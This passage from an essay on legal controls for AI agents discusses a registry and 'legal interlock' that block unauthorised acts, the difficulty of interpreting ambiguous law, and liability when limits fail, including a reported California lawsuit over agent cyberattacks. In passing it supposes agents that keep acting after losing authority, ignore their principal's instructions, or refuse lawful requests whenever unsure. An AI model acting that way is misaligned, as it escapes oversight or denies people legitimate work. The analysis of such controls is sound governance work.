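*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which puts the check outside the agent. In this design, a public registry links each agent to an identified person or organisation, and digital legal documents attached to the registry entry set out what the agent has authority to do. Before each act, software called a "legal interlock" applies these documents and the laws in force at that moment, and can block the act. For example, a payment above a set amount between two government agencies might need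 approval from both agencies' systems.

If the responsible body withdraws an agent's authority, all credentials based on that authority become invalid, including those of any agents that the agent has created. Other organisations' systems would then refuse to deal with any of these agents. A log would record how long the original agent kept acting after losing its authority, which could matter in court.

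This would help because an organisation dealing with an unfamiliar agent often can't tell whom it represents or what it has permission to do. But the architecture is still a proposal, and a simulation to compare ways of setting it up is only planned. It can block unregistered agents only where organisations have adopted it, so a criminal could use one elsewhere.

### Who interprets the law

Some legal rules are easy for a machine to apply. EU law generally limits the payment period between businesses to 60 days, and the invoice agent can easily check that limit. But the businesses can expressly agree on a longer period if it isn't "grossly unfair" to the supplier. Two judges might disagree about whether 90 days is grossly unfair to a small printing firm, and to decide, the agent would have to consider normal practice in the trade and the company's reasons for wanting longer to pay.

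An agent could refuse whenever it was unsure whether a request was lawful, but then it would often refuse lawful requests, and a lawyer would face a long queue. It could follow the company's own legal advice, but the company has an interest in a convenient answer. Following official guidance would make agents more consistent, but it could weaken the protection that O'Keefe and colleagues want against unlawful orders from officials, because the same government might be writing the guidance. The body that runs a registry would have a similar power if it could switch off anyone's agents.

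Courts could correct a wrong interpretation, though possibly after an agent had applied it thousands of times. The approach therefore seems best suited to clear prohibitions, such as the ban on paying a sanctioned company, and to serious crimes that almost everyone can recognise. In less clear cases, the agent could ask a person before acting, if the action can wait.

### Who answers when a limit fails

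When a limit fails, the failure alone doesn't show who was at fault. Blycha and colleagues quote three British AI researchers who wrote to the UK's AI minister that security controls "do not define who is responsible for an agent's actions". Registration would help an injured person find someone to sue, but a court would still have to decide whether the defendant was liable. Placing a legal duty on the agent itself doesn't help with compensation, because the agent has no money.

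A lawsuit may test the legal duties of companies whose safeguards fail. On 16 November 2026, the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes deciding who should answer for a failure based on where the process broke down. If the invoice company never told its agent to be careful with new bank details, the company has to answer for the payment to the fraudster because it wrote an inadequate agenda. If the company gave that instruction and the agent ignored it, the vendor has to answer because it was supposed to supply an agent that follows instructions.

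Suppose instead that the company and the vendor did everything reasonable, and the fraudster also faked the phone call. The paper holds that the company still owes the supplier an explanation, even though nobody deserves blame, because it had the chance to take precautions when it decided to use the agent, whether or not it could have foreseen this particular trick. Both the company and the vendor can owe a full explanation for the same loss. An explanation won't repay the money the supplier borrowed for wages, and the paper leaves compensation to the law.
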